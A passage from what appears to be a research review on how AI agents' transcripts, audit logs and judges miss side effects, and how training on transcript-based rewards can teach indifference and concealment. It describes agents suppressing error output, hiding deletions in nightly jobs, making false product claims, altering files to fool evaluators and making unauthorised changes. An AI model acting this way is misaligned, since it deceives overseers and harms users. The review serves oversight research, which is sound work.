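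Korman describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Either way, someone investigating a leak could not have learned from the log that Copilot had read the file.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would come on 17 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same date for the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros then tested Copilot and found that the records did include the files it had consulted.

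Korman and Microsoft disagreed over whether to tell customers. Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the standard public label for a software vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it issues one when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. After Korman objected, Microsoft explained that it had rated the problem "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with Microsoft's written policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem.

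Microsoft's reasoning works for flaws that are harmless once repaired, but this fix improves only future log entries and leaves the old gaps in place. Korman points out that hospitals and other regulated organisations use these logs to show who has seen personal data, and that courts use them as evidence. An organisation that doesn't know about the gap will treat a missing entry from early 2025 as proof that nobody used Copilot to read the file. The case for telling customers therefore seems strong, even if few of them lost entries.

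It is unknown how many organisations have incomplete logs. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August probably does, because the problem could occur by chance, but this is an inference from one person's experience. Korman couldn't include a screenshot of the accidental case because Copilot had shortened its chat history. The database entry is based only on Korman's article, and the later test confirmed the fix but did not measure the damage. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier, so the logging gap may have lasted much longer than six weeks.

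When Copilot reads a file, the log normally records this as part of a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user. Korman thinks this is correct, because the user never opened the file directly. But it left customers with no file-access entry in the user's name to compare with the incomplete Copilot entry.

### Reasons to keep less

Companies have good reasons not to log everything. A log of everything an agent read is a second copy of that material, often accessible to different people. OpenTelemetry warns that message contents are likely to include personal data. An older version of its guidance, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any program that could capture prompts to let users turn this off, and gave privacy as the first reason. OpenAI advises Codex customers to log prompts only if their policy explicitly permits storing them, because prompts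 can contain source code. It also advises them to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive. A password in a shell command, for example, is logged with the rest of the command.

The repaired audit log gives a company's investigators better evidence, but it can also create legal work by giving opponents in a lawsuit more files to request. Office 365 for IT Pros passes on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the log shows Copilot consulted a file for an employee, the other side may demand the file as possibly relevant, even if Copilot opened it only briefly during a search.

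Reading the logs also costs money. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that it can be too expensive to have the strongest models read million-token runs several times while the evaluator refines the instructions, and that the budget might be better spent on more test runs. They answer that studying an existing run is cheaper than producing another, because an agent processes its context again at every step, whereas a judge needs to go through it only a few times. This argument is persuasive for a benchmark but less so for a company whose agents serve customers all day, because those runs happen anyway and judging them is an added expense.

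A judge may also do worse with more text, as when the models in *World of Workflows* missed more violations in longer runs. But a company can store the full record and show a judge only part of it, which leaves the rest available if the verdict looks doubtful. Restricting access is therefore a better way to protect privacy than never recording the text. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it if an investigation needs them. They would set a longer period from the start for agents that can, for example, make purchases from a user's account. Both proposals would still require a company to hold sensitive data for a while, which customers with no-storage agreements have refused.

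### What regulators and researchers ask developers to keep

Record-keeping rules could settle some of these choices, but a rule that requires records of events, such as calls and messages, may not produce a record of their effects. Ezell and colleagues note that under the EU AI Act, a company whose AI poses systemic risk must tell the authorities about serious incidents. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed signatories to report the chain of events that led to an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and to include a root cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU had not yet described how to carry out this analysis or what information to base it on.

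That wording covers events, and includes effects only as the harm that prompts a report, so nobody would investigate 310 lost invoices until someone noticed they were missing. According to Ezell and colleagues, the Act's documentation requirements for general-purpose AI cover matters such as the system's architecture, training and test results. This information describes the system and would not help anyone reconstruct a particular run.

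*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* goes further and recommends that developers store, by default, every input and output of the model and of the surrounding software, including the parts that filter text or pass on tool results. In addition to these events, it recommends keeping details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In the notation used earlier, developers would record $s$ and $s'$ as well as the call and the return text.

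Ezell and colleagues explain that an agent's activity log is not enough because it may consist of browser snapshots, which might not show that somebody agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. But a developer can supply such details only if it has access to them, as OpenAI did with Operator, which used OpenAI's own browser rather than the user's. A developer has no access to the state of a supplier's order system or a recipient's mailbox. Ezell and colleagues also list the tool's state as data that developers should keep for investigators, not as a basic fact to include in every incident report, so an effect might stay unknown unless someone had already decided to investigate.

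Kirgis and colleagues ask for the inputs, execution and outputs of every evaluation run. Execution includes the environment state and error messages returned to the agent after a call, so it covers state only as far as a tool reported it. They describe the evaluation harness as tracking the environment, but their practical rule, that it must not leave out significant parts of the agent's run, mainly requires recording events.

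Their emphasis follows from the problem they set out to solve, scoring by outcome alone. A coding agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. The log contains the deletion command, so a reader can tell the two failures apart. Kirgis and colleagues say that log analysis is not sufficient for trustworthy evaluation, but they also call it the only mechanism that can surface the most important risks. The second claim is too strong, because reading a log cannot reveal effects that the log didn't record.

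OpenAI's own practice is closer to what a judge of side effects needs. Its security team uses conventional system logs to learn that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection, then reads the Codex logs to find out why.

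## What training rewards when the score depends only on the record

If two runs give a judge the same view, the judge has no basis for scoring them differently. The score may still vary, because people get tired and model judges sample their answers at random, but the odds of each score depend only on the view $v$:

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{run}) = P(\text{score} \mid v(\text{run}))$$

If the judge is shown the same information about two runs, the runs get the same average score, even if they changed the environment in different ways. This holds whether the judge is a person, a model, a fixed rule or a panel of all three, and however capable the judge is. The score doesn't reflect effects that were never recorded, or anything that a logging setting removed before the judge saw the record.

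### A careful run and a quick run

Suppose finishing a task is worth 8. An agent can do it carefully, which subtracts 1 for effort, or quickly, which avoids that effort but does damage of 10 that the record doesn't show.

| | Careful run | Quick run |
|---|---|---|
| Finished task | 8 | 8 |
| Effort | −1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **7** | **8** |
| Unrecorded damage | 0 | −10 |
| **True value** | **7** | **−2** |

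Training on the score makes the quick run more common, although it is worse by 9.

Developers do charge for effort. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, subtracts a penalty for long sequences of calls. A careful agent makes extra calls, for example to list the matching accounts before deleting them. (EnvFactory also compares the final database with a correct one, so it would catch damage there.)

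Even a small penalty for effort can be enough to make training favor quick attempts over careful ones. The training method described earlier takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for attempts at the same task, and divides by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 attempts are careful and 8 are quick, the average score is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each quick attempt gets +1 and each careful one gets −1. Reducing the effort penalty from 1 to 0.01 would not change these values, because the division removes the size of the gap. With a penalty of 1, by the time all 16 attempts are quick, the average score has risen from 7.5 to 8 and the average true value has fallen from 2.5 to −2.

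The quick method may do damage only some of the time, but it scores 8 whether or not it does. If the probability of damage is $q$, the method's true value averages $8 - 10q$, so the careful method is better whenever $q$ is above 10%.

If effort isn't penalised, both runs score 8 and training favours neither. But the careful method can lose if it sometimes fails. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits this case. The agent can do nothing, do the task recklessly, or do it carefully with a small chance of failing. A reckless success and a careful success look the same to the judge, and a careful failure looks like doing nothing. The judge can therefore set only two scores, one for "done" and one for "not done", and no pair of scores makes the careful method the best choice. The reckless method wins if "done" scores higher, because it always gets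 that score, and doing nothing wins if "not done" scores higher.

### The judge's belief and the apparent return

Lang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, a system fits a reward to their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Their model has these parts:

- A run is a sequence of environment states $\vec{s}$. Its *true return* $G(\vec{s})$ is the sum of the rewards for those states, with later ones possibly discounted.
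- An *observation function* $O$ gives what the judge sees in each state. Several states can look the same.
- The judge's *belief* $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability the judge assigns to each possible run after seeing the observations $\vec{o}$.
- The *apparent return* is the true return averaged over the runs that the judge thinks may have happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

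The judge prefers the run with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the gap between the two runs is large. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF favours the policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, but the user wants the one with the highest average true return, $J$.

A run's *overestimation error* $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* $E^-$ is the same in the other direction. The paper then defines two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

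- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimation error is higher, and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The agent looks better partly because the judge is more mistaken about it.
- *Overjustification*: the average underestimation error is lower, but so is $J$. The agent corrects the judge's low opinion at a cost greater than the correction is worth to the user.

Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return with one that maximizes true return but not apparent return. If observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

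The proof is short. For every run, $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so the averages for any policy satisfy

$$\overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

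The theorem doesn't guarantee a loss, since the two kinds of best policy may coincide, and it doesn't predict how large any loss will be. The term "deceptive" doesn't imply that the agent intends anything. The judge in the model works out averages perfectly, an assumption Lang and colleagues call optimistic. They also assume that the observations depend only on the environment, whereas a real agent writes part of its own transcript. Both simplifications probably make the model's judge harder to mislead than a real one.

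Lang and colleagues extend the result from RLHF to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same algebra applies to a model judge that scores each run, if the score is the judge's estimate of the run's value.

### The software-installation example

In the paper's main example, an agent installs Nvidia drivers, which are worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming graphics chips. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth $-5$. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the command to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no line in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth $-5 - r$.

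The judge reads only the log. If it reports the drivers and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers or CUDA failed and the agent hid the error. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the judge gives to the hidden failure. A silent log then looks worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$, while a visible failure looks worth $-4$. Hiding the error pays whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is about 83%. A judge who thinks that 80% of silent logs omit a failure still rewards hiding failures, because the judge scores a visible failure lower than a suspected one.

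The table gives the values in two cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with $r = 1$.

| What the agent does after the drivers | CUDA works half the time, $p_H$ = 50%: apparent | True | CUDA works one time in ten, $p_H$ = 90%: apparent | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | −2 | **1** | −4.4 | **1** |
| Installs CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | **3.5** | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 4.5 | **3** | −2.86 | **−3.4** |

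In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but training selects the version that hides them, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second case, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. The suspicious judge mistakes stopping for a hidden failure, so training selects an installation that is likely to fail but shows its errors, which is called overjustification.

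Lang and colleagues tested such cases by simulation. They fitted a reward model to a synthetic judge's choices over the 28 pairs of different runs, then computed the best policy for that reward. They did this 10 times in each of four settings, two with CUDA and two with another package. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings. When they varied the penalty and the judge's belief, the CUDA agent switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicts.

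The experiment confirms the algebra in a world with seven states. It didn't use a language model, so it can't show how often real agents end up with such policies.

### Distrust of silence and long logs

A judge that treats silence as a bad sign can cause problems, as the second software example shows. The agent has installed Python and may install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the installer is silent unless it fails. A verbose option also reports success, but in a long log that the user would prefer not to read.

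In the paper's test, the installation works half the time. The paper's formulas imply a reward of 5 for a quiet success, 4 for a verbose success and −1 for a failure. The average reward is therefore 2 for the quiet installation, 1.5 for the verbose one and 0 for stopping.

Suppose the judge thinks only 10% of silent logs mean success. Stopping then looks worth 0.5, the quiet installation −0.25 and the verbose one 1.5, so training selects the verbose installation. If the judge instead thinks 90% of silent logs mean success, stopping looks worth 4.5, more than either installation, and the agent learns not to install NumPy.

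Quiet installation is the best policy, but it never scores highest, however much the judge trusts a silent log. Stopping produces the same silent log as a successful quiet installation without risking a visible error, so it always scores higher. Making the judge more or less suspicious only changes which mistake training rewards.

This model omits another drawback of long transcripts because its judge reads everything, while real judges, as in *World of Workflows*, may not. An agent that learns to print a confirmation after every step could benefit from looking thorough while making its transcript harder to check.

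### When feedback still identifies the true return

Lang and colleagues also prove that the gap disappears, so that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, if the judge knows the agent's exact policy, understands the environment and updates beliefs perfectly. Such a judge could get the average right without reading a log, by working out what the policy does. They call this case unrealistic, and in training the policy changes with every update.

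Even this judge can't separate two attempts with the same view. Suppose an agent is careful half the time and quick half the time, with the values from the first table, and the attempts look identical to the judge. The judge correctly estimates that the attempts are worth 2.5 on average, so it scores each one 2.5. A training method that compares one agent's attempts then finds no difference in score and leaves the agent unchanged. The judge's knowledge would help a developer choose between two finished agents, one always careful and one always quick, but it wouldn't make the mixed agent always careful.

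Another approach is to give the training system a model of the judge's belief, so that it can correct for what the judge couldn't see. Theorem 5.2 states how much this can recover. With unlimited comparisons and a known belief, the feedback fixes the true return up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which consists of the changes to the return that the judge's choices can't reveal. In the paper's notation, the ambiguity is

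$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ turns rewards for states into returns for runs, and $\mathbf{B}$ turns those returns into the averages the judge acts on. A change to the returns belongs to the ambiguity if state rewards can produce it and it averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible view. If zero is the only such change, the feedback identifies the true return.

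The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Runs with unmistakable logs determine the value of stopping after Python is installed. Since the evaluator's belief about silent logs is also known, subtraction then gives the value of a success that leaves a silent log.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of the judge's choices. A system that settles on the wrong values would learn to discard errors every time.

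In the simulations, a system given the judge's belief found the best policy in three of the four settings. It failed in one CUDA setting because of the ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other to luck.

This is consistent with the argument about identical views. The system in Theorem 5.2 infers values for states from the judge's choices, but it needs access to the states to apply those values, so the reward is no longer a function of the view. A developer who has only transcripts can't apply the values.

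By Theorem 5.4, small errors in the assumed belief lead to only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, some rewards that fit all the feedback produce even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

The larger obstacle is obtaining the judge's belief, because nobody reading a transcript assigns a probability to every possible history of a company's database. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with *features*, higher-level properties such as whether a robot grasped a ball, and represent a belief as the strength of each feature in the judge's mind. They prove under what conditions this is enough to recover the true return, but concede that nobody can list the features a person uses. They suggest building an approximate belief model from a large pretrained model.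 The paper is purely theoretical, so whether this would work for a judge of tool calls is still an open question.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the reward itself, without a judge. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually means letting another fall.

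In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, the optimum puts those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

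Theorem 1 generalises this. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, though that value may be tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, an attribute the reward omits must be able to fall far enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails.

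For tool-using agents, the most doubtful assumption is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something that the reward counts. This holds if an agent deletes other people's files to make room for its own output. But leaving 310 invoices alone may not reduce an agent's reward, in which case training doesn't push it towards deleting them. The possible damage also depends on how far the attribute can fall, which is much further for an agent with an administrator role than for one with access to a single scratch folder.

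Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes can prevent the loss caused by omitting attributes from the reward. The first is to require the agent to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. The second is for the person to inspect the world at intervals and change the reward, which works if the agent moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Both require someone to find out whether the omitted attributes have changed, and a transcript may not record that.

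Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning to agents with many tools. They prove that an optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates, and argue that more tools make this worse because tools interact in pairs. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so a testing budget that grows in step with the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the pairs. They ran no experiments. Their model also allows for the agent's existing dispositions, which keep some effort on unscored qualities, so an agent that was careful before this training may stay fairly careful.

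### Indifference and concealment

An agent trained only on what the record shows may become *indifferent* to unrecorded effects, because they never change its score. It may also learn *concealment*, moving harm that the judge would have penalised to somewhere the judge can't see.

In the invented account-closing run, the agent deletes the 40 accounts and loses 310 invoices with them, but the loss doesn't affect its score because no version of the transcript mentions the invoices. Suppose instead that the transcript did list the invoices, and that the judge gave lower scores to runs that lost them. An agent that put the deletion inside a nightly job would leave only "job created" in its transcript and would avoid the penalty. Training would then make the nightly job more common, even if the agent first tried it by chance.

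A more attentive judge can't correct an agent's indifference to effects that the record omits. It can also strengthen the incentive to conceal effects, because hiding an effect benefits the agent only if the judge would have penalized it. If the judge never notices deletions, for example, the agent has no reason to hide them. Improving the judge without expanding the record could therefore lead agents to hide harm they would otherwise have left visible.

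Wang and Huang similarly distinguish an agent that shifts effort within a fixed evaluation from one that makes the evaluation less effective. They prove results only about the first kind, and conjecture that agents become the second kind above some level of capability. The CUDA example suggests that this level could be very low, since concealment there takes only a short addition to a command.

### Developers who train on text

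Several teams have described training tool-using agents on rewards computed from text. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, partly because real tools are expensive to build and maintain. A language model turned existing runs into checklists of yes-or-no questions, at about $0.10 a run. During training, a judge model used the conversation so far to answer the questions. A side effect that the checklist doesn't cover leaves the reward unchanged, even if the text states it.

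During the agent's training, another language model simulated more than 5,000 tools, except where the system could replay a recorded output. A deletion in this training removes nothing, because the environment consists only of text. The agent can't do unrecorded damage there, but its score also never drops for habits that would cause such damage with real tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a similar simulated environment, without access to the real one.

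*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) covers agents for Atlassian's workplace software. It states that every reward signal comes from the trace of tool calls, with no live service in the training loop. The checker is fast and consistent because it examines only the arguments and order of the calls. However, two runs with the same calls get the same reward even if their consequences differ.

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses a check that resembles a state check but replaces the database with a "proxy state" that a language model infers from the full trace. A judge model then compares the proxy state with the desired outcome. Because the proxy state comes from the trace, it can include effects inferred from the trace but not effects that left no evidence there.

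Other developers combine training signals. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, describes rewarding complete success and also re-evaluating runs with rubrics. It warns that an agent that stops early can look fluent while failing the task.

Training with rewards based on text does improve agents by some outside measures. Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 8 points on τ²-bench, which checks the final database. The judged text evidently reflected the changes those tasks asked for well enough to train on. The result doesn't show what happened to effects that neither the checklists nor the benchmark covered.

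These papers concern small and mid-sized models. They don't reveal how the companies behind the leading commercial agents compute their rewards.

### Training evidence for each problem

Lang and Forré describe a 2024 toy-world experiment by Cloud and colleagues that demonstrates this indifference. The agent learned to approach a ghost, which was a bad goal. Its overseer could tell that it had reached a goal, but not whether that goal was the ghost or a diamond, which was the good one.

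*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) offers an analogy from language models. It reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning picked up needless tool use from superficial cues in the prompt. The habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. The original reward didn't measure whether tool use was necessary, and adding a reward for using tools only when necessary removed the habit without hurting task performance. The needless calls wasted time and money but weren't hidden, so this isn't evidence about unrecorded harm.

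*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 existing models across 201 office-style tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal, the model also made a change the user hadn't authorised. Leaving out tasks with ambiguous instructions lowers this to 4.1%. A reward for reaching the goal would count all of these runs as successes, so it could reinforce the unauthorised changes. But the study didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that training raises the rate.

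Caution that agents learn where effects are recorded may carry over only partly to settings where they aren't. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each tool is labeled by whether it reads, writes or destroys, and a program replays each run to check, among other things, that the agent asked before doing anything irreversible. Training on examples from this office raised a small model's task success from 53% to 99% there, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. In the shop, the model kept its efficient habits but lost much of its habit of asking for confirmation, apparently because it had tied that habit to the names of the tools.

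Evidence on models looking good at the expense of outcomes is stronger, but it comes from giving advice rather than using tools. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to recommend products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the simulated customer could not. In one version, the customer rated the chat as soon as it ended, and in the other, only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they had bought had the resolution they wanted.

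When the judge rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training while customers' true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot learned to recommend two televisions as having 8K resolution when neither did. When the judge saw the outcomes before rating, satisfaction and true benefit rose together. The same pattern appeared for restaurants and online courses, and a study with human participants also favoured the chatbots trained with outcomes shown. Both versions used the same kind of judge and differed in what the judge had seen, so this is a fairly clean test of the general argument. But the harm came from false statements to a customer, and no agent changed a file or a database.

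Lang and Forré summarize a case closer to tool use, a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model modified a file without the knowledge of a simulated evaluator. The evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist. The experiment shows that a model can alter the evidence an evaluator relies on, but not how often training on transcripts would teach an agent to do so.

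No published study appears to have trained two copies of one tool-using agent on the same tasks, with one reward based only on the transcript and the other also based on the environment state. Counting both agents' unrecorded side effects would measure indifference. Measuring concealment would also require checking whether the first agent moved penalised actions into scripts, scheduled jobs or other places missing from its transcript. Without this direct test, the claim that transcript-based training makes real agents more harmful rests on the mathematics and on experiments that each lack the tools, the training or the hidden effects.

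## How well judges detect side effects from transcripts

The argument about identical views implies a limit on what a judge can detect, but measuring how well judges use the evidence they get requires experiments. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared judges' verdicts with faults the researchers had planted, programmed graders' results and experts' labels. The scores range from barely better than guessing to perfect, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the judges saw and what counted as a detection.

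### Planted faults at a support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online retailer's support desk to produce runs whose faults are known exactly. The agent has seven tools and must follow a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, and then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case. Its reply may claim only what the tools' return texts support. A fixed script follows this procedure to produce correct runs. To produce a faulty run, another program changes one step of a correct run and replays the calls, so the return texts still come from the environment.

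The refund tool issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, much as a real payment service would. An agent can therefore break the procedure and still get normal responses from its tools.

The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. In four of the six kinds, the reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. Mohammadi set up one model, Qwen2.5 14B (a small model from 2024), as two judges. The reply-only judge got the customer's request and the final reply, with an instruction not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault. The step-checking judge got every step and had to compare each one with the procedure.

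For the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs. It can't have detected these faults, because it received exactly the same text for each faulty run as for the correct run it came from.

### Paired discrimination

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is its *recall*. Recall doesn't reveal whether the judge would have flagged the same run without the fault. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run $\tau_i$ with its *clean parent* $\tau_i^0$, the correct run it came from, and calculates the *paired discrimination*:

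$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags faulty runs and clean parents equally often, regardless of its recall.

In 50 of the faulty runs, for example, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of these runs, a recall of 34%, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parents, so its paired discrimination was 0.

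| What the agent did wrong | Reply-only: flagged | Reply-only: $\Delta$ | Step-checking: flagged | Step-checking: $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
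| Stopped before resolving the case | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Nothing (the 100 correct runs) | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The 76% detection rate for unauthorised refunds, the fault that costs the most money, is especially misleading because the judge also flagged most correct refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee. Among correct escalations, it flagged 10 of the 16 in which the order had already been refunded and none of the other 50. An agent can pay out the wrong amount only where a refund is due, so those faults all occurred in cases that the judge tended to flag anyway.

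Grouping the faults by severity doesn't solve the problem, because all of the reply-only judge's paired discrimination came from the two kinds of fault that change the reply. Its paired discrimination was 0.39 for faults that led to a wrong outcome for the customer and 0.05 for those that didn't. It flagged 84% of the first group and 45% of the second, and these rates alone would suggest that it catches the serious faults.

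Recall can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In October 2026, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the model-serving software. Recall on the four kinds of fault fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at 0.

When instructed to check every step, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its recall was 99%, compared with 86% for the much better step-checking judge in the table, so a developer who looked only at recall would have chosen Llama 3.1 8B.

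Paired discrimination requires a matching correct run for every faulty one. A simulation can provide these matches, but a live service doesn't. Developers working with live runs can at least measure how often the judge flags similar runs that are known to be good.

### What step-by-step checking caught and missed

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

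All of these faults were visible in the steps. When the agent refunded too much, the call contained the amount paid and an earlier return text the amount authorised. The result shows that a small model can find a discrepancy between two lines of a six-step run. It doesn't extend to effects that no return text mentions, such as the 310 invoices in the account-closing example, or to runs with hundreds of calls.

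The same judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi created these faults by adding one of four sentences, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", to an otherwise correct reply. No return text in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge found each of the six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

The judge's nine detections depended on the wording. It flagged a promised voucher in 8 of 8 runs, but flagged the other three sentences in only 1 of 42. A keyword search of its written explanations found that 39 of the 41 explanations for missed runs discussed the reply, and 11 of them mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Sampling the judge three times and taking a majority vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the samples mostly made the same mistakes. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that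 the vote missed, none of the three samples flagged the run.

An invented promise is a claim about the environment state. To catch it, a judge has to notice a missing call, such as one to cancel a subscription, which is harder than spotting a wrong call. Mohammadi cites related problems in other test environments. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that agents claimed successes the environment state didn't show, both on τ²-bench and on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Model judges also struggled to catch these false claims.

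Planted faults may also be easier to catch than the ones agents make on their own. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 further runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 of them faulty, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same October session. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if the issue were resolved, which never happened in the planted faults. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few runs and the same model was both agent and judge.

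### Violations that a full transcript did not reveal to a judge

A support desk with seven tools is a narrow test. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, built 300 tasks that range from scheduling and email to video analysis and professional advice. They record each run through three *evidence channels*:

- an execution trace, with the agent's calls and the return texts
- audit logs kept by the simulated services, with the requests each service received
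- a snapshot of the environment after the agent has stopped, including the files it produced

The benchmark's own grader combines programmed checks with model judgments and can use all three channels. It scores a run as

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

Safety covers rules built into ordinary tasks, such as not contacting certain people or exposing a password. Robustness is the share of tools with planted errors that the agent later got to work. Because the safety score multiplies all the others, a run with a violation that the grader misses gets the same score as a run that broke no rule.

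Ye and colleagues compared this grader with a single model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on more than 2,000 runs by five models. They gave the judge the whole conversation, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. They withheld only the audit logs and the snapshots. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader found (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness failures (13%).

The judge missed 44% of safety violations, but Ye and colleagues' explanation suggests that it had the evidence to detect them. They say the grader found the violations by matching fixed rules against the parameters of tool calls. The judge could read those parameters in the transcript and the rules in the source code, but they report that it couldn't apply the rules reliably and sometimes rationalised what the agent had done.

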